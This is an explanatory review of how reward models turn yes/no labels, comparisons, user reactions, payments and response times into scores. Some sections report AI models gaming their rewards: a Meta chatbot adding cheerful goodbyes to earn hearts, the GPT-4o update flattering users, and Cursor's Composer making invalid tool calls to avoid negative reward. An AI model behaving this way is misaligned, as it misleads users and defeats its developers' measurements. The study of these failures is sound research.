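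In a further test, experts picked 100 excellent answers and 100 poor ones. The quality labels moved the scores of the excellent answers to 7–9 and those of the poor answers to 1–3. This makes it easier to set a cut-off for acceptable answers, but it provides no evidence about whether the difference between an 8 and a 9 means anything, which a developer would need to know to compare two good answers such as A and B.

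### Models trained on comparisons

Pairwise models are not certain to do better, even though they are trained to predict comparisons. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. They used an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two options to convert the four scores into each answer's probability of being the best, then calculated ECE over all the answers.

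Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but a developer who chooses the most accurate model may not get the best-calibrated one. The link was strongest for safety and for noticing answers that miss the question, and weakest for math and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that answers in the first two categories can be partly right, while a small slip in math can ruin the whole answer, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

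Low ECE is particularly easy to achieve in this test. A model that gave each of the four answers a probability of 25% would have an ECE of zero, because one answer in four is correct. The researchers also left out a category of prompts with several correct answers, which didn't fit their method. A good measure of intensity should produce small gaps on those prompts.

Predicted choice shares have to be checked against a different standard, the votes of several annotators. Thies and colleagues describe how Halpern and others train a group of reward models so that the fraction favoring an answer matches the fraction of annotators who favor it. This method predicts the share by counting models, so a single score gap doesn't have to represent how much annotators disagree.

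In an earlier study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured what they called preference strength by training ten Bradley–Terry models on the same comparisons in different orders and averaging their score gaps for each pair. A positive average means the models agreed with the annotator. One of the largest gaps, 9.16, was between refusing to give out a singer's home address and providing it. Two nearly identical questions about a running routine had a gap of 0.003. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models favored the answer the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on those labels.

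The researchers then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs, sorted these by score gap, and compared its labels with the original annotators' in groups of 500:

| Average score gap | GPT-4 agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Largest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Most negative | 16.4% |

Score gaps therefore predicted well whether a second judge would agree. This agreement is closer to choice share than a benchmark's answer is, but the second judge was one language model, and agreement can be near 100% whether the preference is strong or slight. Calling the gap "preference strength" assumes that agreement rises with the strength of the preference, as it probably does for the home address.

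*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship for a judge that reads both answers and picks the better one. The researchers measured its confidence as the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts. Accuracy rose steadily with this difference, so they had the judge reconsider only when it was below 5 (99.3% confidence).

Their results also show that the judge was overconfident. Having it reconsider every verdict, including those above 99.3%, raised accuracy from 81.9% to 84.2% on RM-Bench and from 69.1% to 71.6% on JudgeBench, another benchmark. The judge must therefore have initially got at least 2% of all the pairs wrong with a confidence above 99.3%. A calibrated judge would get fewer than 0.7% of its verdicts at that level wrong. Zhu and colleagues needed only a rough guide to which pairs were difficult, and the confidence worked well for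 that purpose.

### Graded human ratings

The most direct way to test a classifier trained on yes/no labels is to check whether its scores follow people's graded ratings. Sentence acceptability suits this test because average ratings of sentences are very reliable. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), the first large collection of acceptability judgements for training neural networks. It has more than 10,000 sentences from the linguistics literature, each with an expert's yes/no label. As in the case of the single expert who always gives the same answer, these labels don't record how many people would accept a sentence.

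Researchers already use confidence from CoLA classifiers as a graded measure. *RoMe* (2022), a method for evaluating generated text, trains a language model on CoLA and scores grammar by the probability the model gives to "acceptable". The classifier correctly labelled 80.6% of sentences from sources outside its training data. Accuracy measures only how often the label is right, so a classifier could do equally well with confidences unrelated to degrees of acceptability.

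*The Acceptability Delta Criterion* (Vázquez Martínez, 2021) argues that tests should check whether language models track degrees of acceptability, and proposes a dataset of replicable human judgements for this. Three models trained on CoLA correctly classified about 94% of the dataset's minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is acceptable. This is strong evidence that yes/no labels teach a model to order sentences correctly. The proposed criterion is stricter because it also requires the model's scores to follow the human judgements in degree, which accuracy on pairs can't establish.

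*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared several ways of getting a language model that acts as a judge to score chatbot answers. The usual way is to ask the judge for a rating, but this produces unstable ratings and many ties. Even the most consistent judges repeated their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

The researchers tried three alternatives. The first averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives one answer a 50% chance of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, the answer scores 7.6. Another answer with a 10% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 30% of an 8 scores 7.2, although the most likely rating for both is 7. The second asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The third uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations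 and is trained on examples labeled good or bad.

These are the results for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. The correlations are with human ratings from 1 to 5 in two datasets, BiGGen Bench and FLASK:

| Score | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation, BiGGen Bench | Correlation, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
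| Stated rating, 1 to 10 | 74% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Probability-weighted rating | 80% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Probe trained on good/bad labels | 80% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The weighted rating was 6 points more accurate than the stated one, but its correlation with human ratings was about the same. Accuracy also rose by 4 points for both Llama-3.3-70B and Selene-1, a model trained as a judge, while average correlation barely changed. Using the probabilities therefore seems mainly to break ties. It doesn't help with every judge, and Qwen3-14B's weighted ratings were much worse than its stated ones.

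The probe is the closest of the four to a reward model trained on acceptability labels, although its labels came from splitting pairs into chosen and rejected answers. It tied for the best accuracy on pairs and had the highest correlation on BiGGen Bench, but it had the lowest on FLASK, slightly below that of the probability of "yes". The researchers suggest that training with binary cross-entropy pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1. They found that the probability of "yes" also clusters near those values.

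The correlation for "yes" may be weak partly because it used the probability rather than its log-odds, and so gave almost no weight to differences among answers that the judge was sure were good. Converting to log-odds would spread those answers out without changing their order. This might bring the scores closer to the human ratings, but it would also magnify any overconfidence.

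## Reward models trained on user reactions in deployed products

A company with a public chatbot can get good/bad labels without paying annotators, because some users click hearts and thumbs on its replies. Developers have trained reward models on these clicks and tested the results on real users. These models can predict future clicks quite well, but users choose whether and when to react, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people prefer the reply.

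### Meta's heart-reaction model

Users of Meta AI, a chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called P[Love] to predict the probability that a reply gets a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up.

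About 0.1% of replies get a heart. The researchers raised this to 10% in the training data, so 100,000 of the million examples had hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, and the chatbot's reply. The label was 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, so a 0 could mean that the user disliked the reply, liked it without reacting, or never finished reading it.

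On later conversations, P[Love] had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, so a reply with a heart outscored one without a heart 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations with different people. The classifier could therefore do well by identifying which conversations attract hearts, even if it couldn't identify the better of two replies to the same message.

The researchers tested a classifier on that second task using annotators' labels rather than user reactions. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. The classifier was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the difference shrank with more data.

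### What the resampling does to the scores

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% makes every probability from P[Love] too high. Suppose a reply has a probability p of getting a heart in real use, and the developer keeps a fraction k₁ of replies with hearts and k₀ of the rest. In the training data, the odds of a heart are then

(p · k₁) / ((1 − p) · k₀)

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds in training = log-odds in use + log(k₁/k₀)

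The overall odds of a heart rose from 1 to 999 in use to 1 to 9 in training, so k₁/k₀ is 111 and its logarithm is 4.71. Training therefore adds about 4.7 to every score:

| Chance of a heart in use | Score in use | Score after resampling | Confidence after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | −8.52 | −3.81 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 0.5% | −5.29 | −0.58 | 36% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.11 | 53% |

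The predicted probabilities are wrong by a factor of 50 or more, but the gaps between scores are unchanged. A developer can recover the real probabilities by subtracting 4.7 from each score. Nobody seems to have corrected the published averages this way. Before Meta trained the chatbot to earn hearts, its replies had an average P[Love] of 0.022, about 22 times the real rate.

The gaps between scores stay the same only if the chance of keeping an example depends only on its label. If a developer kept farewells without hearts at twice the rate of other replies without hearts, farewells would score 0.69 too low compared with other replies. Han and colleagues report no major filtering, so the condition probably holds for P[Love].

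### What a correlation of 0.95 supports

Before using P[Love] for training, the researchers checked whether it could predict the results of past live tests. They had ten versions of the chatbot's language model answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in the rate of heart reactions when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make P[Love] useful for deciding which version to release.

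This is evidence about the average share of replies that get a heart. Each user in a live test normally gets only one version, so nobody compares replies from both. If a new version raises the share from 0.10% to 0.13%, 130 of every 100,000 replies get a heart instead of 100. The test doesn't show whether users who got the other 99,870 replies would have preferred the old ones. Hearts could become more common because a few people love the new style, even if most people slightly dislike it.

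The correlation also can't show how strongly users preferred a reply, because they can only give the same heart to a pleasant farewell as to advice that saved them a trip to the hospital.

### More hearts, worse replies

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with a combination of rewards. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on P[Love]:

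| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts, live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts in the live test, so hearts rose from roughly 1,000 to 1,100 with one new version and to 1,280 with the other. The 95% interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

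Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and has no natural zero. The score differences of 0.07 and 0.25 are easier to interpret. If the helpfulness model is well calibrated and the gap is the same for every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the first version's 52% of the time and to the second version's 56% of the time. Annotators would therefore probably have liked the second version least, although it earned 28% more hearts.

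The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users also gave the most hearts in the training data. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and false replies. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely heart a refusal.

P[Love] also rewarded goodbyes, because people often give a heart as they leave a good conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The language model learned to write endings like "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, it replied to a user's hello by wishing them a wonderful day. The two versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

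Doubling a very small probability adds 0.69 to the score. If we read that gap as a choice share, we would predict that 67% of people prefer a reply with a goodbye to an average one, which is clearly wrong for someone who has just said hello. P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well, since its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%.

### What silence means

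*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between liking a reply and acting on it. A developer sees a positive reaction only if the user does both. Someone who copies a useful factual answer into a document may never copy anything from a friendly chat, however much they enjoy it. Users who don't react can therefore include people who liked the reply.

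Treating silence as "not good" distorts score gaps even if everyone who likes a reply is equally likely to react. Suppose 90% of users like answer A from the bathroom example and 60% like answer B. Users who like a reply click thumbs-up 1% of the time, and users who dislike one click thumbs-down 2% of the time. A classifier would learn different gaps depending on what the developer does with the silent users:

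| Labels | Good labels for A | Good labels for B | Score gap | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user's opinion | 90% | 60% | 1.79 | 86% |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without silence | 82% | 43% | 1.79 | 86% |
| Thumbs-up or anything else | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.41 | 60% |

Discarding silence works here for the same reason that resampling was harmless. Displeased users react twice as often as pleased ones, but that difference depends only on the label, so it shifts every score by the same amount. When silence counts as bad, the gap is roughly the logarithm of 0.9/0.6, because the log-odds of a rare event almost equal the logarithm of its probability. The distortion is worst for good replies. If 99% of users like one reply and 90% like another, counting silence as bad shrinks the gap from 2.40 to 0.10. Hearts have no negative counterpart, so discarding silence would have left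 Meta with only one label.

A heart might instead mean that the reply was above a very high threshold. The threshold model would then apply, and no heart would mean that the reply was below the threshold. But the share of replies that get a heart is so close to zero that the estimated gap between two replies would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise.

People also differ in how readily they react. Imagine that 10% of users heart 1 in 100 of the replies they like, and everyone else hearts 1 in 10,000. The first group would give about nine tenths of all the hearts. Suppose 90% of that group like a bubbly reply and 60% like a plain one, while 60% of everyone else like the bubbly reply and 90% like the plain one. Overall, 87% of users like the plain reply and 63% like the bubbly one. The bubbly reply still gets 40% more hearts, and a classifier would score it 0.34 higher.

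Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by training one model to estimate whether the user liked a reply and another to estimate whether the user would react. They tested the method on datasets with known ratings, converting the ratings to good/bad labels and hiding some of the labels to imitate silent users. Their method explained 31% of the variation in the true labels on one dataset and 52% on another, compared with 12% and 15% when silence was treated as bad. On the second dataset, their method's advantage was about 10 percentage points when 90% of satisfied users reacted and about 65 points when only 10% did.

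These are large improvements, but the researchers chose how the simulated users reacted. In real data, if 0.1% of users give a reply a heart, everyone might like the reply, with 0.1% of them reacting, or half might like it, with 0.2% of those reacting. The data contain only the product of the two probabilities, so separating them requires a further assumption or more evidence. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who liked the reply and who would have reacted are correct.

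### When people react

Another team at Meta had similar trouble with thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained the main reward model on annotators' comparisons. They also trained classifiers to predict user reactions, including whether a user would click thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

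In a small study, both of these classifiers largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. Like the 0.95 for P[Love], this is agreement about averages across versions. Nie and colleagues still concluded that the classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a language model could exploit four biases in them.

One problem with labels from user reactions is delayed feedback. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathroom, and it first asks which products they have. The user answers, gets good instructions and clicks thumbs-up on the instructions. The chatbot's question made those instructions possible, but its label is 0 because the user didn't click thumbs-up on it. A classifier trained on such labels favors long answers over clarifying questions.

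The second bias arises because people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and wishes for a good night are common. P[Love] had the same bias toward "bye".

The share of positive labels also varies between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier can learn to predict the label from the task instead of from the quality of the reply. If role-play gets more positive labels, a reply that makes an ordinary conversation sound romantic might score higher than a better one. Binary Classifier Optimization weights its examples by prompt to avoid the same problem.

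Finally, a user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may click thumbs-up on a mediocre reply. The classifiers relied too much on how satisfied users seemed in earlier turns. Every candidate for the next reply shares those turns, so a classifier that relies on them will give the candidates similar scores even when people would strongly prefer one of them.

The team ended up using these classifiers only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies for training data. Comparisons by annotators weren't a complete solution either. During development of version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in the live test the depth of engagement (how much people used the product, among those who used it at all) fell by 2.9%.

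The pairwise scores also weren't comparable across prompts, as we would expect when training never fixes a zero point. Longer conversations got lower scores, so when the team picked the prompts with the lowest average scores as the "hardest", it selected four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. The team switched to picking the prompts whose replies varied most in score. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect that measure.

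### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate how much the user ratings contributed.

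The size of score gaps matters when a developer adds rewards together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.3 on thumbs, the honest reply still leads by 0.4. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering one leads by 0.2. Doubling every gap in the thumbs reward would have the same effect as doubling its weight, although it wouldn't change which reply either reward scores higher. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers only illustrate how adding a useful signal can reverse a decision.

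Live tests didn't reveal the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

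OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction more weight. A thumbs-up records how someone feels just after reading a reply. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan, the user may click thumbs-up that day and lose money on the plan months later.

### Coding edits and mental-health conversations

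Later systems use behavior closer to what users are trying to achieve. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is better evidence than a click because the user has to go on working with the code.

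Composer still learned to exploit missing feedback. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and the developers at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed the problem by counting these calls as failures.

Cursor's model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up classifiers, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions because a question that got no reaction counted as a bad reply. Discarding replies that got no reaction preserved the score gap between A and B in the earlier example, but only because the replies didn't affect which users stayed silent. A language model in training can learn to write replies that affect whether users react.

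Another approach is to predict many reactions instead of one. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about what users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, will do, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or return on a later day. Some predictions cover the same behavior over different periods. The researchers chose replies using a weighted sum of 26 of the predicted probabilities, then tried simpler rewards in conversations with simulated users.

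Rewarding only agreement raised predicted retention (the chance that a user comes back) by 95% as much as rewarding the full sum did. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and expressed less distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding only long messages led the simulated users to express more distress and rumination. In a live test, a model trained with the full sum improved retention among real users.

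The weighted sum makes it harder for a language model to exploit any single reaction, but the gaps between its scores depend on the weights, which the researchers chose. The scores therefore reflect the researchers' judgement of how much an insight is worth compared with a complaint. To learn what the difference is worth to users, the researchers would have to ask users or observe what they give up to get it.

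## Studies that measure strength of preference directly

Some researchers have asked people what they would pay for a better answer, timed their choices, or had them rate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. We can use these measures to check the size of the gap between two outputs' scores, as well as which output scores higher. Researchers have applied them almost entirely to models trained on comparisons.

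### Why comparisons can't always identify the better model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the language model a developer would prefer. Suppose two models give different answers to only two prompts. On the first prompt, model 1 gives safe medical advice and model 2 gives dangerous advice. On the second, model 1 makes a spelling error and model 2 doesn't. A developer of a health chatbot prefers model 1, but a developer of a spelling tutor might prefer model 2. Both developers prefer the safe advice and the correct spelling, so they would label every comparison identically. However many comparisons they label, an algorithm that gets only these labels must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

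Choice shares don't solve the problem, because the spelling error and the medical error both lose nearly every comparison.

Training does force such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

To choose between models, a developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, measured in a unit that means the same on every prompt. The zero point can differ between prompts without changing which model the developer prefers.

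### Asking people what they would pay

People can state the strength of a preference in money. Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, to judge over 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the labeler picked the better answer and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In some versions, the labeler instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labelers said that giving these values took about 6–10% longer per pair than just picking an answer.

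In one example, someone asked about common data structures. One answer listed and explained them, and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The labeler valued the difference at 6.34. In another example, the question was about the term "nuclear family". Both answers were accurate, but one was more formal and informative, and the value was 0.13.

The reward model learns from these payments by minimizing

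( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

where w is what the labeler would pay to get y′ instead of y. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough payments, maximizing this reward produces the preferred model, assuming that a dollar is worth the same to people however much they have already spent. They also adapted DPO to use the payments, and called the result Cardinal DPO (CDPO).

On new pairs, the squared error between CDPO's reward gaps and the labelers' payments was 55.92% lower than for ordinary DPO, which shows that the payments contain information a model can learn and apply to new pairs. But the test favors CDPO as a comparison of the two kinds of label, because CDPO trained on payments and the test measures how well the models predict them. Squared error also penalizes a model for using different units. If labelers would pay 1, 2 and 3 for three improvements and a model's gaps are 2, 4 and 6,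 the gaps are perfectly proportional to the payments but the average squared error is 4.67. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to have the same spread as the rewards of Bradley–Terry models, which should reduce this problem, but a correlation would have avoided it.

They also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of one pair, while the spread of payments across thousands of pairs depends mostly on which pairs the researchers chose.

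### Do the payments lead to better models?

The most relevant experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge the models as a whole. The labelers compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. (Ties count as right for both.)

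This is direct evidence that payments help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the labelers who named the prices also chose the models, and may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied the labels. CDPO's training data included the exact reward gaps, while DPO's showed only which answer had the higher reward. CDPO's answers earned 50% more reward on average than DPO's, but no human labeler could report so exactly how strongly they prefer an answer.

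The researchers then trained both methods on the human data:

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer gets the higher reward | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

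The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO did better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. But both methods ranked the answers barely better than chance. The results also changed a lot with β, the setting that controls how far the model can drift from its starting point. With β at 0.01, CDPO gave the preferred answer the higher reward 65% of the time, and DPO 50%. With β at 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time. The results vary too much to establish how much the payments help.

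The payments were hypothetical too. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier studies that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. If people exaggerate every payment by the same factor, the ratios between payments stay correct, but the ratios would be wrong if people exaggerated more for some improvements, for example by naming a high price for medical accuracy because it seems responsible.

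With only five labelers, the data can't represent users in general. Each training pair had just one labeler, and on a separate set of shared pairs the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. To make their payments comparable, the researchers divided each labeler's values by that person's standard deviation. This assumes the labelers cared equally about a typical pair. If one person got more serious errors than the others, the adjustment would understate how serious they were.

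### Do acceptability labels escape the theorem?

The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't directly apply to acceptability labels. If a judge uses the same threshold for every prompt, their labels give some information about how answers to different prompts compare, because any output they accept must be better than any output they reject.

In the spelling example, this can help. Suppose 97% of people accept the correct answer about bleach, 95% accept a copy that misspells "chlorine", and 2% accept the dangerous answer. Suppose also that 99% prefer the correct answer to either alternative when they see the two together. The two kinds of label then give very different gaps:

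| Flaw | Gap from comparisons | Gap from acceptability labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 4.60 | 0.53 |
| Dangerous advice | 4.60 | 7.37 |

The two answers differ only in spelling, so nearly everyone who sees them side by side picks the correct one. Few people reject the misspelled answer when they see it alone. The acceptability gaps are therefore a better measure of how much people value the corrections, but they underpredict how many people choose the correct spelling. A gap of 0.53 predicts that only 63% would prefer it.

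The advantage disappears when both flaws make an output unacceptable. If 97% of people accept a good limerick and 2% accept one that doesn't rhyme, the gap in log-odds is again 7.37, even though the unrhymed limerick harms nobody.

The theorem's proof also works for acceptability labels if the judge makes no errors. Suppose model 1's answer is acceptable on the first prompt and unacceptable on the second, and model 2's answers are the other way around. One developer may care far more about the first prompt and another about the second, but both would give the same four labels. The shared threshold doesn't distinguish the developers, because the labels only record whether each answer is above or below it, and the developers disagree about how far above or below it the answers are.

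With a second threshold, labels would give some information about how far apart two outputs are. If judges also say whether each output is excellent, the gap between an unacceptable output and an excellent one must be larger than the gap between any two outputs that are acceptable but not excellent. This holds across prompts if both thresholds mean the same thing on every prompt.

### How long people take to answer

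Researchers can also get more information from a yes/no label by recording how long the rater takes to give it. People usually answer faster when the decision is easy (psychologists call this the chronometric effect), so a quick "acceptable" suggests that the output is well above the threshold.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) tested whether people answer faster when they feel more strongly. They surveyed about 7,500 Americans online on topics such as job satisfaction, happiness, trust and political views. Half of the respondents chose between two answers, such as "rather happy" and "rather unhappy", and the others could also choose a middle answer. A follow-up question then asked people who had said "rather happy" whether they were very or moderately happy. If stronger feelings lead to faster answers, the very happy should have answered the original question faster than the moderately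 happy.

Liu and Netzer adjusted for each person's general speed by dividing their response time by the time they took to state their marital status. After this adjustment, people who gave more extreme follow-up answers had responded faster on average on every question. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of 28 comparisons, but in only 7 of 28 without the adjustment. People who gave the more extreme follow-up answer had been about 36% faster, but the difference was only about 10% when Liu and Netzer compared different answers by the same person.

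The effect is reliable but explains little of the variation in individual response times. The whole regression, including differences between questions, explains about 7% of the variation in adjusted times. In Liu and Netzer's published appendix, the equivalent figure for unadjusted times is about 0.5%. One response time is therefore very weak evidence of how strongly a person feels, though an average over many people can be useful.

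### What response times can identify

Bond and Lang showed that yes/no answers alone almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. Liu and Netzer proved that response times can establish this under much weaker conditions.

Suppose every judge has the same threshold, and response time depends only on how far the output is from it, with greater distances giving faster responses. The share of judges who accept an output within 3 seconds is then the share for whom it is at least a certain distance above the threshold, and that distance is unknown but the same for every output. If answer A gets more acceptances and fewer rejections than answer B within every time limit, then A's utilities are higher than B's across the whole distribution, and stretching the scale can't reverse this.

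A weaker condition is enough to rank the averages. A has the higher average if, at every time limit, the share of judges who have accepted it minus the share who have rejected it is at least as high as the same difference for the other output. The ranking also requires that distance affect speed in the same way for acceptances and rejections.

The condolence letters show what the timing adds. In the earlier example, 70% of readers accepted the plain letter and 60% accepted the religious one, but opinions of the religious letter varied three times as much. If readers answer quickly when a letter's utility is more than 2 units from the threshold, the shares are:

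| Letter | Accept | Reject | Accept quickly | Reject quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 7% | 1% |
| Religious | 60% | 40% | 34% | 18% |

The plain letter has the larger surplus of acceptances among all readers (40 points versus 20), but the religious letter has the larger surplus among quick answers (16 versus 6). The test therefore ranks neither letter above the other. That is correct, because the letter with the higher average changes with the weight given to strong feelings.

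In the survey with two answers, Liu and Netzer could rank groups on job satisfaction, social life and willingness to take risks, but often not on patience. When the survey also offered a middle answer, they couldn't rank any groups. Someone who quickly chooses the middle answer isn't near the threshold for either of the other answers, but we can't tell which threshold they are closer to. Timed yes/no labels can therefore be more informative than timed labels with three options.

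*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalizes the result to any choice between two options. The share of choices going to each option fixes only one point of the distribution of utility differences, the fraction below zero. Response times add another point for each time limit, but we don't know the distances between these points unless we know exactly how speed depends on utility.

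Their theorem shows how to proceed without knowing how speed depends on utility. A researcher assumes some plausible relationship between the two and uses it to estimate the whole distribution. If a feature of that estimate would stay the same under every other relationship the researcher considers possible, the true distribution has it too. For example, the output with the higher median keeps the higher median under any stretching that applies equally to both outputs. But a finding that one gap is five times another would hold only if the other possible relationships differ by a constant multiple, so measuring trade-off value would require knowing almost exactly how speed depends on utility.

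Response times would also provide information about the expert who always accepts answers A and B. If she takes 2 seconds to accept A and 5 to accept B, she probably considers A better, although her labels are identical. But chatbot answers take time to read. A is thorough and B is one sentence long, so she could easily take longer to accept A even if she likes it more.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn preference strength from signals, such as response time, that are comparable only within a group. A slow reader might take longer to give a confident answer than a fast reader takes to give a hesitant one. The method therefore divides comparisons into groups, such as those made by one annotator, and uses only the order of response times within each group.

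Suppose an annotator chose between two outputs three times, in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank treats this as a ranking of the three preferences from strongest to weakest and adds a fixed item with a strength of zero at the bottom. The reward model predicts the strength of each preference as the score gap between the chosen and rejected outputs. If those gaps are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the probability it gives to the fastest choice being ranked first is

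e^1.7 / ( e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^0 ) = 0.50

The model then computes the probability that the next choice takes second place from among the remaining items, and so on. Training raises the product of these probabilities, which pushes every gap above zero, so that the chosen outputs score higher, and makes the gaps larger for faster choices. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

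The researchers introduced the Pearson distance correlation to test whether the gaps have the right sizes. It is the correlation between the absolute true gaps and the absolute predicted gaps over many pairs. Doubling every score or getting the direction of a preference wrong doesn't change it. A model could therefore have high accuracy and a low distance correlation, or the reverse.

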